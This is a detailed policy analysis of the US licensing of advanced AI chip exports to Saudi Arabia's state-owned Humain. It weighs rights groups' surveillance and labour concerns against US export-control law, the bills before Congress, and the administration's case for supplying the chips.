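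SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, made the fullest argument in a 2025 study of AI investment in the Gulf. Its main concern is who owns AI, which it does not consider harmful in itself. SMEX argues that where the state owns the infrastructure and treats dissent as a crime, the same chips that serve a hospital could be used to monitor a whole population. It also acknowledges, as other critics do not, that models trained in the region could handle Arabic dialects better than Western models, whose moderation systems often take down legitimate Arabic posts. SMEX relied on public documents and news reports and interviewed nobody, so its study contributes more argument than new evidence.

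Academics and journalists raised similar concerns. In the week of the first deals, Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, warned that AI could become a stronger "digital authoritarian tool", a phrase borrowed from a political scientist. The article, *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions* in The African Mirror, also cites a 2022 Ipsos survey in which 76% of Saudi adults thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 52% across all the countries surveyed. *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism* (Toukan, 2025), published in November, days after the licences, placed the Gulf deals in the context of a worldwide decline of democracy. An analysis in Inkstick, mainly about the Emirates, argued that the United States would stay ahead in AI even without Gulf deals that lack human rights protections.

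The best-known organisations have said much less about the chips. On 10 November 2025, as the crown prince prepared to visit Washington, 11 groups including Human Rights Watch, ALQST and DAWN (the Washington organisation that Khashoggi founded) issued a joint statement, available from Freedom House (2025). They called for the release of prisoners, an end to travel bans, a halt to executions and better protection for migrant workers. They did not mention AI, although the US government approved the chip sales that month. Amnesty International's *President Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman Must Address Human Rights* (2025) does not mention it either. When Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, DAWN (2025) objected to trade deals that came with American security guarantees, which is a different complaint from an objection to hosting AI computing.

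As of early December 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and DAWN appear to have published no statement specifically on the chip sales. Access Now, which objected to AWS's cloud region, seems not to have extended that objection to the chips. Saying that "human rights organisations" oppose the sales is therefore a little imprecise. Smaller groups focused on the Middle East have explicitly opposed them, while the larger ones have supplied most of the reasoning through their work on cloud data, PIF and Saudi repression in general.

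### What Saudi law lets the state demand

The oldest argument is that the Saudi state can compel a company to hand over data on machines in the kingdom. The Human Rights Watch statement on Microsoft explains most of the law behind this argument. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports a rule that data be stored locally, and credits it with drawing American cloud companies into the country.

| Rule | What it provides | Why it matters for a data centre |
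|---|---|---|
| Anti-Cybercrime Law (2007) | Makes it a crime to produce, send or store material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy | Officials could demand a user's data to investigate the offence |
| Counter-terrorism law | Treats some nonviolent speech, including about the king and crown prince, as a terrorism offence | Prosecutors can bring a graver charge over the same kind of post |
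| Data protection law and its regulations | Give government agencies sweeping powers to access personal data | The privacy law offers little protection against the state itself |
| Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework | Providers must remove or block unlawful content on request, and report any they discover "without undue delay" | The provider has to inform on its own customers |
| Local storage rule | Citizens' personal and financial data must stay in the kingdom | More data comes within reach of the other rules |

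Because these rules are public, this is the best-documented part of the groups' case. The groups can only predict that officials would use the rules against an American cloud company. None cites an instance in which Saudi Arabia obtained customer data from an American cloud region in the kingdom. Their nearest precedent is the paid insider at Twitter. If that data had been stored in Riyadh, officials might have obtained it through an order under Saudi law, without a bribe.

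Saudi Arabia claims authority over data on its territory. SMEX's *Mapping Tech Companies’ Cloud Expansion in the Gulf* acknowledges that governments commonly have such control, but objects because of how Gulf governments have used it. The SMEX (2024) report behind that brief covers American providers as well as Chinese ones, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, so the same objection would apply to a cloud region run by a Chinese company.

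The argument applies only partly to AI data centres. The state hardly needs a power to compel disclosure on Humain's own clusters, because it owns the operator. The power matters more for foreign tenants and for American companies that hold Saudi customers' data, since they might otherwise refuse. It matters least for a cluster that only trains a model on data from abroad, because an official could demand the model or the training data but would learn little about any Saudi critic.

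### Orders from prosecutors

The legal power to demand data worries the groups more because, they argue, companies in Saudi Arabia cannot challenge a demand before an independent court. Events on social media in 2026 gave them strong evidence for this.

X resisted Saudi requests to block critics' accounts in May but began complying on 13 July. It has since blocked at least 65 of them inside the kingdom, including those of ALQST, its founder and the academic Madawi al-Rasheed, according to ALQST's *X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts* (2026). The account holders all received the same ruling from the Saudi Public Prosecution, which accused them of breaking the Anti-Cybercrime Law but did not identify the offending posts. A document attributed to the prosecution gave X 48 hours to comply and ruled out any appeal, according to *X notifies several opposition activist accounts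 of official requests to block them* by Sanad, a Saudi rights group in Britain.

Meta restricted more than 100 Facebook and Instagram accounts from March onwards at the request of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Some of the orders concerned reporting on the regional war, as ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes. By 20 November, Meta, X, Google, Snap and TikTok had restricted more than 300 accounts in Saudi Arabia at the government's request, according to DAWN's *Meta, X, YouTube, Snap, TikTok* (2026), a joint statement with ALQST and three other groups.

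A prosecutor used the cybercrime law to issue these orders to American companies without going through a judge, and the companies complied. X's delay shows that a company can resist for a while. But blocking an account is a much smaller step than handing over a user's private messages, and a company might agree to block accounts while fighting an order for messages. The restrictions apply only inside Saudi Arabia, and none of the groups alleges that the companies gave the authorities the account holders' data.

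### Assessments that outsiders cannot read

The groups also judge the companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply regardless of Saudi law. Under the principles, a company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even if the local government does not. It should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how its business could harm people and deciding what to do about it. It should also check whether a government's request is consistent with international standards before complying. The principles are not binding law and carry no penalties of their own, but a company that ignores them faces criticism and may upset its investors.

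Microsoft had signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, an industry code that it cited in its reply to Human Rights Watch. Companies that sign the code support laws that let governments request data through a transparent process in line with human rights standards. Human Rights Watch argued that Saudi law falls far below that standard. However, the code does not require companies to stay out of countries with worse laws, and Microsoft evidently did not read it that way.

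The companies in these cases have given outsiders very little to check. Google said it had an assessment but did not describe the measures that followed. Microsoft kept its answers private. Meta told the people it blocked that it "took into account human rights implications", and 12 groups have asked to see how. This supports the claim that the companies have not published adequate due diligence, but it does not show that they did none. An unpublished assessment may contain security details that a company has good reason to withhold, but people whose data is at risk cannot rely on safeguards they know nothing about.

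There is even less to examine for the AI chips. When the Humain deal was announced, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AI, like electricity and internet, is essential infrastructure for every nation." That is a reason to sell to any country, whatever its record, and it does not address what a particular government might do with the chips. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New analysis* (2025) criticised Nvidia's due diligence on forced labour among suppliers. It examined 45 technology companies, whose average score was 20 out of 100, but did not cover what customers do with the products.

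SMEX wants the US Congress to make such assessments compulsory. Under its proposal, American companies would have to publish an assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, then check regularly whether they were following the plan. The law would also cover subsidiaries and subcontractors that have access to data, which could include an American company's local partners.

### Humain's owner and the crown prince's standing

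Another objection is that the deals strengthen a company under the crown prince's control. Human Rights Watch has warned about his economic power for years. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which then had about $700 billion, was buying into American technology firms. A later report by Human Rights Watch (2024) found that PIF had "facilitated and benefited from human rights abuses". The report advised companies to carry out due diligence before dealing with the fund and to avoid anything that would improve the reputation of officials credibly accused of serious abuses.

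Nobody disputes that the crown prince controls Humain through PIF, but it is less clear how much a chip sale strengthens the fund, since Humain pays Nvidia for the chips. Humain gains if it can rent out the computing capacity, as under its revenue-sharing deal with Together AI, or use it to build services that Saudi ministries depend on. If the data centres lose money, PIF will be poorer. The argument is therefore stronger when it rests on control, because a larger share of the country's computing would belong to a company that answers to the crown prince.

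The second argument is that the deals make the crown prince respectable. Rights groups made this argument against PIF long before Humain existed, mainly over sport. In February 2025, Human Rights Watch, DAWN and three other groups accused the fund of using an investment conference in Miami to whitewash Saudi Arabia's rights record. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch made the same point about the November visit to Washington, saying the crown prince was trying to "rebrand himself as a global statesman" (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Human Rights First (2025) objected to the red-carpet welcome and also criticized President Biden for meeting him in 2022 and granting him immunity from a lawsuit over Khashoggi's death.

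Fortune reports that Huang attended the White House dinner for the crown prince during that visit, and that Humain announced its chip plan with Nvidia and Amazon on the same trip. During Trump's Gulf tour that May, a White House spokeswoman had not answered when the Associated Press asked whether the president had raised human rights, according to an AP report in Newsday. How much the chip deals added to the crown prince's standing is a matter of judgement, because Trump would probably have received him warmly without them.

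### From past spying to future use

The case against the chips goes beyond its evidence when ADHRB predicts that, without proper regulation, the Saudi authorities "will undoubtedly" use their growing expertise in AI to suppress dissent. ADHRB bases this prediction on the fact that Saudi Arabia has spied on dissidents with digital tools.

The fact is well established, including in an English court, and it shows that Saudi officials were willing to spy even on people in Britain and Canada. The conclusion also requires that security agencies get time on the machines and that the machines let them do something they could not do already. ADHRB offers little support for either point. Its main example is facial recognition, which it acknowledges cities around the world already use. The only ministry known to use Humain's Nvidia cluster is the Ministry of Commerce.

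Other critics make more limited claims, which the evidence supports better. Shafiabady wrote that the expansion "creates further opportunities" for misuse. SMEX warned of faster repression if the state builds the chips into its surveillance systems. On the public evidence, misuse is a serious possibility. That may be enough for the groups' purpose, because officials have to judge the risk before they license an export, and they normally consider the buyer's past conduct. However, ADHRB's article gives no estimate of how likely misuse is, or how much 18,000 chips would increase it.

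### Evictions and migrant labour

Another set of objections does not depend on anyone misusing the chips. Humain's campus at Oxagon is part of NEOM, a vast PIF-backed development in the north-west. Arab News gives the campus's planned capacity as 360 MW, while MEED describes a 1.5 GW campus that Humain is building with the developer DataVolt. The two figures may refer to different phases.

Saudi authorities have forced members of the Howeitat tribe off their land to make way for NEOM. When the 18 groups wrote to Microsoft in May 2023, three members of the tribe faced execution on terrorism-related charges for resisting. UN experts had urged all companies involved, including foreign investors, to make sure they were not causing, contributing to or directly linked to the abuses. "Directly linked" is the broadest of these terms. It can cover a company that took no part in an eviction but has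 a business relationship with those who did, and any case against Nebius or a chip supplier would probably depend on it. The evictions are well documented, but the groups connect them with NEOM as a whole, not with the land under the data centre.

The evidence on labour comes from related industries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) interviewed Nepali and Bangladeshi migrants who had worked on nine renewable energy projects in the kingdom, including NEOM's green hydrogen plant. More than half described five or more indicators of forced labour. In August 2026 the centre published a second report, on whether such workers can get redress.

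No comparable study of data centre workers seems to exist. But migrants who build data centres come under the same sponsorship system, kafala, which ties a worker's right to stay in the country to one employer. The system was still in force in 2025, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Saudi Arabia 2025*. A worker who leaves a job because the employer withholds wages therefore risks losing legal residence. Most of the Oxagon campus is not yet built, so Humain's foreign customers could still make inspections and wage checks a condition of their contracts.

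## Lawmakers' objections and the place of human rights in US export rules

Members of Congress began objecting to the Saudi chip deals within days of the first announcements. Their main fear is that China will get the chips or use them remotely, and few have linked the sales to how Saudi Arabia treats its critics. Under export law, officials can weigh the risk of human rights abuse before they license AI chips, but no rule requires them to refuse a sale because of it.

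### The senators' letter of May 2025

On 19 May 2025, eight Democratic senators asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to reconsider the deals with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The signers included Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior member on the committee that oversees export controls.

The senators mention human rights once in their letter (Senate Democrats, 2025). They call both countries important partners, then ask for "important guardrails on human rights and potential downstream exportation" of the technology to Russia and China. They do not explain what a human rights guardrail would be. They also mention mass surveillance once, listing it with bioweapons, advanced military systems and cyberattacks as things that powerful AI could make possible. They say these dangers are why President Biden had controlled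 the chips, with a particular focus on China. They do not suggest that the Saudi government might carry out the surveillance, and they do not mention Khashoggi or spyware.

Most of the letter is about China. The senators note that both Gulf states had worked with the Chinese company Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese army and built ties with Chinese military universities. They warn that China's army could use Gulf data centres to train models for use against American troops. They also complain that American start-ups were already waiting for chips, since Nvidia's newest processors were backlogged until the end of 2025. They point out, too, that Saudi and Emirati funds had bought cryptocurrencies from Trump's family.

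Because of this weighting, the administration could meet most of the letter's objections by guaranteeing that no Chinese company would get access to the chips and that American buyers would come first, even if Humain let the Saudi police use the machines to search citizens' posts. The introduction to the accompanying press release, Senate Democrats' *Trump's Middle East Chip Deals Are the 'Art Of The Steal'*, likewise covers China, American jobs and the president's finances but not human rights. This emphasis may have been tactical, since a Republican administration was more likely to listen to an argument about China.

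The administration seems not to have replied publicly to the senators, and it appears to have given no answer on human rights. Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* reports that the administration insisted at the time that the Emirati agreement had safeguards against diversion, but had not responded to requests for comment on the Saudi one.

### The crown prince's visit and after

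Congress received the crown prince warmly in November 2025. Semafor's *Congress mimics Trump's Saudi embrace* (2025) contrasts the visit with 2018, when the Republican senator Lindsey Graham said that only someone "willfully blind" could miss the crown prince's part in Khashoggi's death. Asked about it again, Graham replied, "I want to look forward." Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Saudi Arabia "essential" to America's future in the region and was more worried about the Trump family's business there. As a senator in 2018, Rubio had disputed the first Trump administration's claim that nothing directly linked the crown prince to the murder. He sat in on the Oval Office meeting during the 2025 visit.

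Some members did object, but none of their reported remarks concerned AI chips. Mark Warner, who had signed the May letter, said he believed the US intelligence agencies on Khashoggi's death, and the Republican Rand Paul said he would not have invited the crown prince. Sanad reported that Bernie Sanders called the crown prince a dictator who had ordered Khashoggi's killing, and that Richard Durbin urged Trump to make human rights central to the talks.

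The only deal over which members raised human rights that week was the proposed nuclear power agreement. The Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro's *Castro, Markey, Colleagues Urge U.S. to Apply Highest Nonproliferation Standards* (2025) describes a letter to Rubio that asked for the strictest terms and cited growing human rights concerns. Warren and her fellow Democrat Chris Murphy wrote a separate letter the same day about the technology deal with the Emirates, not the Saudi one. They accused Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, of possibly shaping it for his own profit, according to Reuters' *Senators press Trump administration over envoy's possible financial conflicts* (2025).

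Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, made a fresh protest over the Saudi and Emirati chip licences in a statement on 20 November. He called the decision "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing, but his objection was entirely about China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi*, 2025).

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has raised concerns closer to those of the rights groups. In an undated document from his office, he wrote that the crown prince "continues to surveil, detain, and torture dissidents". Wyden also wrote the law that led to the release of the US intelligence assessment on Khashoggi.

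Both parties treat surveillance as a reason to withhold chips from Chinese buyers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the China committee, said that American chips must not fuel the Chinese Communist Party's "surveillance state", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*. Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill in August 2025 that would make officials weigh human rights abuse before approving a chip export, but congress.wiki lists China as the bill's only target. Members evidently accept that AI chips can be used for repression, but they have been reluctant to apply that principle to an American partner.

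### How BIS reviews a licence

BIS keeps a list of products that need an export licence, with one or more reasons for controlling each. The reasons include national security, regional stability and crime control, and each has its own policy for judging applications. Handcuffs and fingerprint equipment fall under crime control, and advanced AI chips mainly under regional stability. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can recommend approving the sale, attaching conditions or refusing it. If the agencies disagree, the case can go to a joint committee and eventually to the president.

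Human rights became a factor in US export licensing through the crime-control rules. Until 2020, BIS generally approved exports of crime-control items unless the destination was in civil disorder or there was evidence that its government might have violated human rights. A rule of 6 October 2020, *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons*, changed the test to whether there is a risk that the buyer will use the items in human rights abuses. It also extended the test to all other controlled products, including AI chips, except those controlled because they are in short supply.

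These two changes have opposite effects on a sale to Saudi Arabia. The old test would have counted against the kingdom immediately because of its record, but it did not cover AI chips. The new test does, but it is based on future use, for which there is less evidence. BIS can still treat past repression as a sign of future risk, but an official who wants to approve the sale can reply that nobody has shown Humain's chips being used for repression.

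The wording is also open to interpretation. For products outside the crime-control list, BIS "will review" human rights risk if the buyer could use them "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". A general-purpose chip could meet that test because it can run software that searches for dissidents. But an official might take "specifically" to cover only equipment suited to abuse, such as phone-tapping gear, and exclude general-purpose computers. BIS mentioned telecommunications, information security and sensors as areas of concern but did not define "specifically".

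Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review*, human rights became part of every licence review outside the short-supply category. This slightly overstates the rule, which includes a condition about specific use. A more cautious analysis on LexBlog noted that the rule only sets out what officials should consider and creates no new licence requirement, and that officials had probably often considered human rights before, though less formally.

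The rule therefore requires BIS to consider Saudi repression only if BIS accepts that the chips could be used for it, and even then BIS may approve the sale. Outsiders can hardly check the agency's decision, because the law keeps licence applications confidential. They also have little chance of challenging it in court, because Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. The Commerce Department announced security and reporting conditions for Humain's licence but published no finding on human rights.

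Congress has set stricter rules for some exports. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act bars licences to export crime-control equipment to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, unless the president certifies that extraordinary circumstances exist. AI chips are not on the crime-control list, so this ban does not cover them. In November 2019 Congress also told the president to stop licensing exports of water cannons and other equipment to the Hong Kong police, again unless the president made certain certifications. Congress could pass a similar law naming a Saudi agency and a type of chip, but it has not done so.

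### The Entity List and NSO

BIS can also restrict exports to a particular company or agency by putting it on the Entity List. American firms then need a licence to supply it, even with products that normally need none, and BIS often presumes it will refuse the application. In November 2021 BIS listed NSO, the maker of Pegasus, because NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others.

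This is the closest that US export controls have come to the Saudi spyware cases, but BIS listed only the seller, not the governments that had bought Pegasus. BIS can also list state bodies. In 2019 it added police bureaus in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, along with makers of cameras and facial recognition software, for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2023 it wrote into its regulations that protecting human rights is a ground for listing. BIS could therefore list a Saudi security agency without any new law, and still license chips for Humain. The listing would restrict supplies to the agency, but whether the agency could still rent time on Humain's machines would depend on the terms of Humain's licence. BIS is not obliged to list anyone, so the administration would have to be willing to use this power.

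### The AI Diffusion Rule

The senators also objected to the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports. BIS had issued it in the last week of the Biden administration as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Saudi Arabia was in the middle group with most of the world, including Switzerland and Portugal, so the grouping was clearly not a judgment of countries' human rights records.

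The rule would have given Saudi buyers three ways to get chips. A buyer could order a small quantity each year without a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million units of total processing performance, the BIS measure of computing power. That is about 1,700 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. Larger orders needed a licence and counted toward a national ceiling, which the Biden White House put at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips. Beyond that, a company could apply to become an approved data centre operator, subject to what the law firm King & Spalding called "stringent security standards and quotas".

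Humain's later licence was for up to 35,000 GB300s, each more than twice as powerful as an H100 by the BIS measure. That many chips would have exceeded the national ceiling, so Humain would probably have had to qualify as an approved operator. The Diffusion Rule would have slowed Saudi Arabia's plans and put more conditions on them, but not ruled them out.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). On 13 May, the day Humain and Nvidia announced their partnership, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The administration called the rule too burdensome and promised a replacement.

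After the withdrawal, a rule in force since November 2023 still required a licence for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia and several dozen other countries, which is why Humain needed one. The same rule covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The BIS guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define the term.

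The 2020 human rights policy applies only when someone has to apply for a licence, and the Emirates show that this requirement can be lifted. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, describe a significant relaxation of the controls on the Emirates and find it unclear what Washington got in return. If Saudi Arabia gained the same treatment, BIS would no longer examine each sale or apply the human rights test.

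### Whether Congress can block a chip sale

Under a 1976 law, the president must notify Congress before large arms sales, and Congress then has a fixed period, usually 30 days, to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to block weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The congressional review procedure for arms sales does not cover AI chips for Saudi Arabia. BIS licenses the chips as commercial goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it did not have to submit Humain's licence to Congress. Congress could still stop a sale by passing an ordinary law, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. It would need the same to block an arms sale. The arms procedure mainly gives Congress advance notice and lets a single senator force a vote,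 which makes members take a public position.

Members of Congress have another tool for raising human rights, but it is also tied to military aid. In March 2023 Murphy and the Republican Mike Lee introduced a resolution under the Foreign Assistance Act that could have forced the Biden administration to report on Saudi Arabia's human rights record. The resolution could also have led to a review of security assistance, according to Reuters' *US senators adopt new strategy to push Saudi Arabia on human rights* (2023). Such a report might embarrass an administration that was selling chips, but it would not give Congress a vote on the export licence.

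### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally replaced most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia. It also adds a control on data centres anywhere that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under US arms embargoes.

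The control applies above 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together towards this threshold, and the control still applies if a centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Humain would therefore need American permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company, but would need no new permission under this control to give the same cluster to the Saudi interior ministry.

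BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives national security as the reason for the rule and does not mention human rights. The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists all concern China, diversion or chip manufacturing. The rule covers much of what the senators asked for in May 2025, but not their one request on human rights.

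### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is also close to adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Leaders had not yet released the final text. Two of the bills have little bearing on Saudi repression. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Such a tag could show that a chip was in Riyadh, but not who was using it.

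The AI OVERWATCH Act is more relevant. Warren and the Republican Jim Banks lead the bipartisan Senate version. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that it would apply the arms-sale procedure to AI chips. BIS would send proposed licences to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them. Congress would get this power only over sales to "countries of concern". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee offered in June, lists these as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others, but only from the list of countries under US arms embargoes, which does not include Saudi Arabia.

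For those countries, Mast's text contains a safeguard very like the one rights groups want for Saudi Arabia. Before approving a sale, officials would have to certify that the licence has enforceable means of ensuring that the buyer does not support the state's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. If local law makes companies help the security services, officials would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with that. The licensing provisions do not mention human rights, but officials would find it hard to certify this for Humain, which belongs to the Saudi state and already serves one of its ministries.

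The same text could weaken human rights review of chip exports to Saudi Arabia. It would exempt "trusted" American companies from the chip licence requirement in any country outside Hong Kong, Macau and the arms-embargo list, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. The companies would have to meet security standards, check their customers, go through yearly audits or attestations, and keep most of their computing power in the United States. FDD Action describes the Senate version more narrowly, as a fast track for exports to allies, so the scope of any exemption depends on the final text. Under Mast's wording, AWS could qualify to install its own chips in Riyadh without a licence, and BIS would have no application to review under the 2020 human rights test. Humain would still need a licence for chips it owns.

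## The case for supplying the chips and staying engaged

Supporters of the Saudi deals argue, often in the same speech, that China would sell to the kingdom if America refused, that American technology gives Washington a say in how the kingdom uses it, that foreign business helps Saudi society open up, and that most of the computing will serve companies with no interest in Saudi dissidents. Only the argument about opening up is directly about human rights. US officials present the China argument as a matter of American advantage. Washington's influence and the commercial use of the computing would help Saudi dissidents only if further assumptions hold, and supporters rarely state them.

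### The administration's reasons

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*, a fact sheet from the crown prince's visit in November 2025, covers the AI agreement in one sentence: Saudi Arabia gets access to leading American systems, and the United States protects its technology "from foreign influence". The rest is about what America gains, including nearly $1 trillion in promised Saudi investment and the sale of almost 300 tanks. The fact sheet does not mention human rights. Neither does the Commerce Department's statement on the chip licences, which promises "continued American AI dominance". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S* also describes the AI agreement's safeguards as protection for American technology.

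Two documents from July 2025 set out the policy behind these agreements. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Its chapter on foreign policy mentions surveillance only once, in a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition. The chapter also proposes closer monitoring of chips abroad, but the purpose is to keep them from America's adversaries. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) adds the aim that other countries adopt American "governance models" along with the technology.

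Another reason to supply the chips is Gulf investment in the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the Gulf deals require the buyers to invest at least as much in the United States as they do at home. He wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI", according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*.

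The conditions in Humain's licence are not public, so officials may have considered human rights without saying so. But the administration's own texts contain little that supports the deals on human rights grounds, so defenders have to draw most of their arguments from other sources.

### If America refuses, China supplies

Sacks made the best-known version of this argument a week after Trump's visit to Riyadh. If the United States rejected the Gulf states, he told Fox Business, it would "drive them into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road". Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, and the Belt and Road is China's programme to build infrastructure abroad. Sacks thought China would have loved to make the same deals and that Trump had made them first. The Action Plan makes the same prediction about all of America's partners, and calls a failure to meet their demand "an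 unforced error".

Nvidia makes a commercial case for exporting chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American AI to spread until it becomes the global standard, Tom's Hardware reports. Engineers who learn to program one company's chips tend to stay with them, so a supplier that enters a market early is hard to displace. By March 2026 Sacks regarded the policy as a success. He told a conference in Washington that the decision to sell chips to the Emirates had been a turning point in making American technology dominant, as Combs reported in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (2026).

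OpenAI applied the argument to investment in January 2025, when it published an economic blueprint urging US policymakers to welcome money from the Gulf, which would otherwise go to China, according to Goldman's *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025). Nvidia stood to gain from selling chips and OpenAI from finding investors, so their support is weak evidence that the argument is right.

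These versions of the argument don't address Saudi dissidents, but it becomes an argument about human rights if Chinese suppliers would attach fewer conditions than American ones. Saudi Arabia would then get its computing power whatever Washington decided, and an American refusal would protect nobody and remove the few restraints that exist. This is a serious reply to the rights groups because supporters can accept everything the groups say about the Saudi record, including that the state hunts its critics, and still conclude that American machines are less dangerous in Saudi hands than Chinese ones.

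That conclusion holds only if China can and will supply comparable chips in large numbers, and if Saudi critics would be worse off with Chinese machines than with American ones. Most of the published debate is about whether China can supply the chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued after the first deals that China could not make enough AI chips for its own needs, so every chip it sent to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates would leave one fewer at home. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, treated Huawei's ability to supply the region as an open question.

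Another objection is that Chinese technology is already in the Gulf. Fast Company (2025) reports that most of the building blocks of the Gulf states' AI plans come from Chinese factories, and Fortune reports that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology. Both objections could be right, because China could be short of the most advanced chips and still sell plenty of other equipment. Together they suggest that American sales may do less to keep China out than Sacks claimed, and that an American refusal might leave Humain with fewer good chips than it wants.

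In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for its licence, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had guaranteed American officials that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Supporters can point out that the prospect of American chips won a commitment that a refusal would not have. Opponents can reply that Humain gave up Huawei's equipment so readily that it probably did not think much of it.

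### American rules and the power to cut off supply

The second argument is that a buyer of American technology has to accept American conditions and knows that Washington can stop the next shipment if it breaks them. Unlike the argument about China, this one would hold even if Saudi Arabia had no other supplier.

The power to stop shipments matters because AI chips quickly become outdated. In a January 2026 memo, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that advanced chips are state of the art only briefly before the next generation arrives. A country that wants to stay near the frontier therefore needs new chips every few years, and under the present rules the US government can set terms each time Humain makes a large purchase. Soliman describes the 35,000 chips in Humain's licence as modest, since a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000. He thinks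 the approval matters mainly because it creates a legal framework for a much larger expansion. If so, the conditions in the first licence could shape many later ones.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to turning this into an argument about rights. It accepts that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are not democracies but thinks the partnerships could still project "democratic values", because the United States could build transparency, accountability and security into the infrastructure. But it finds significant gaps in oversight and warns that without effective governance and continued US leverage, the projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". CSET is arguing for a better version of the deals more than it is defending the ones the administration signed.

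Other analysts support the partnerships on condition that Washington bargains harder. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that some cooperation with the Gulf states makes sense for security reasons. But she worried that the United States would sign away its restrictions for short-term gains and that the Gulf states would one day "outgrow the need for the U.S." Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests demanding that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones in sensitive areas. Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government with a big data project in Riyadh. An American company that replaced it would gain some control over a government system, but would also be partly responsible for how officials used it.

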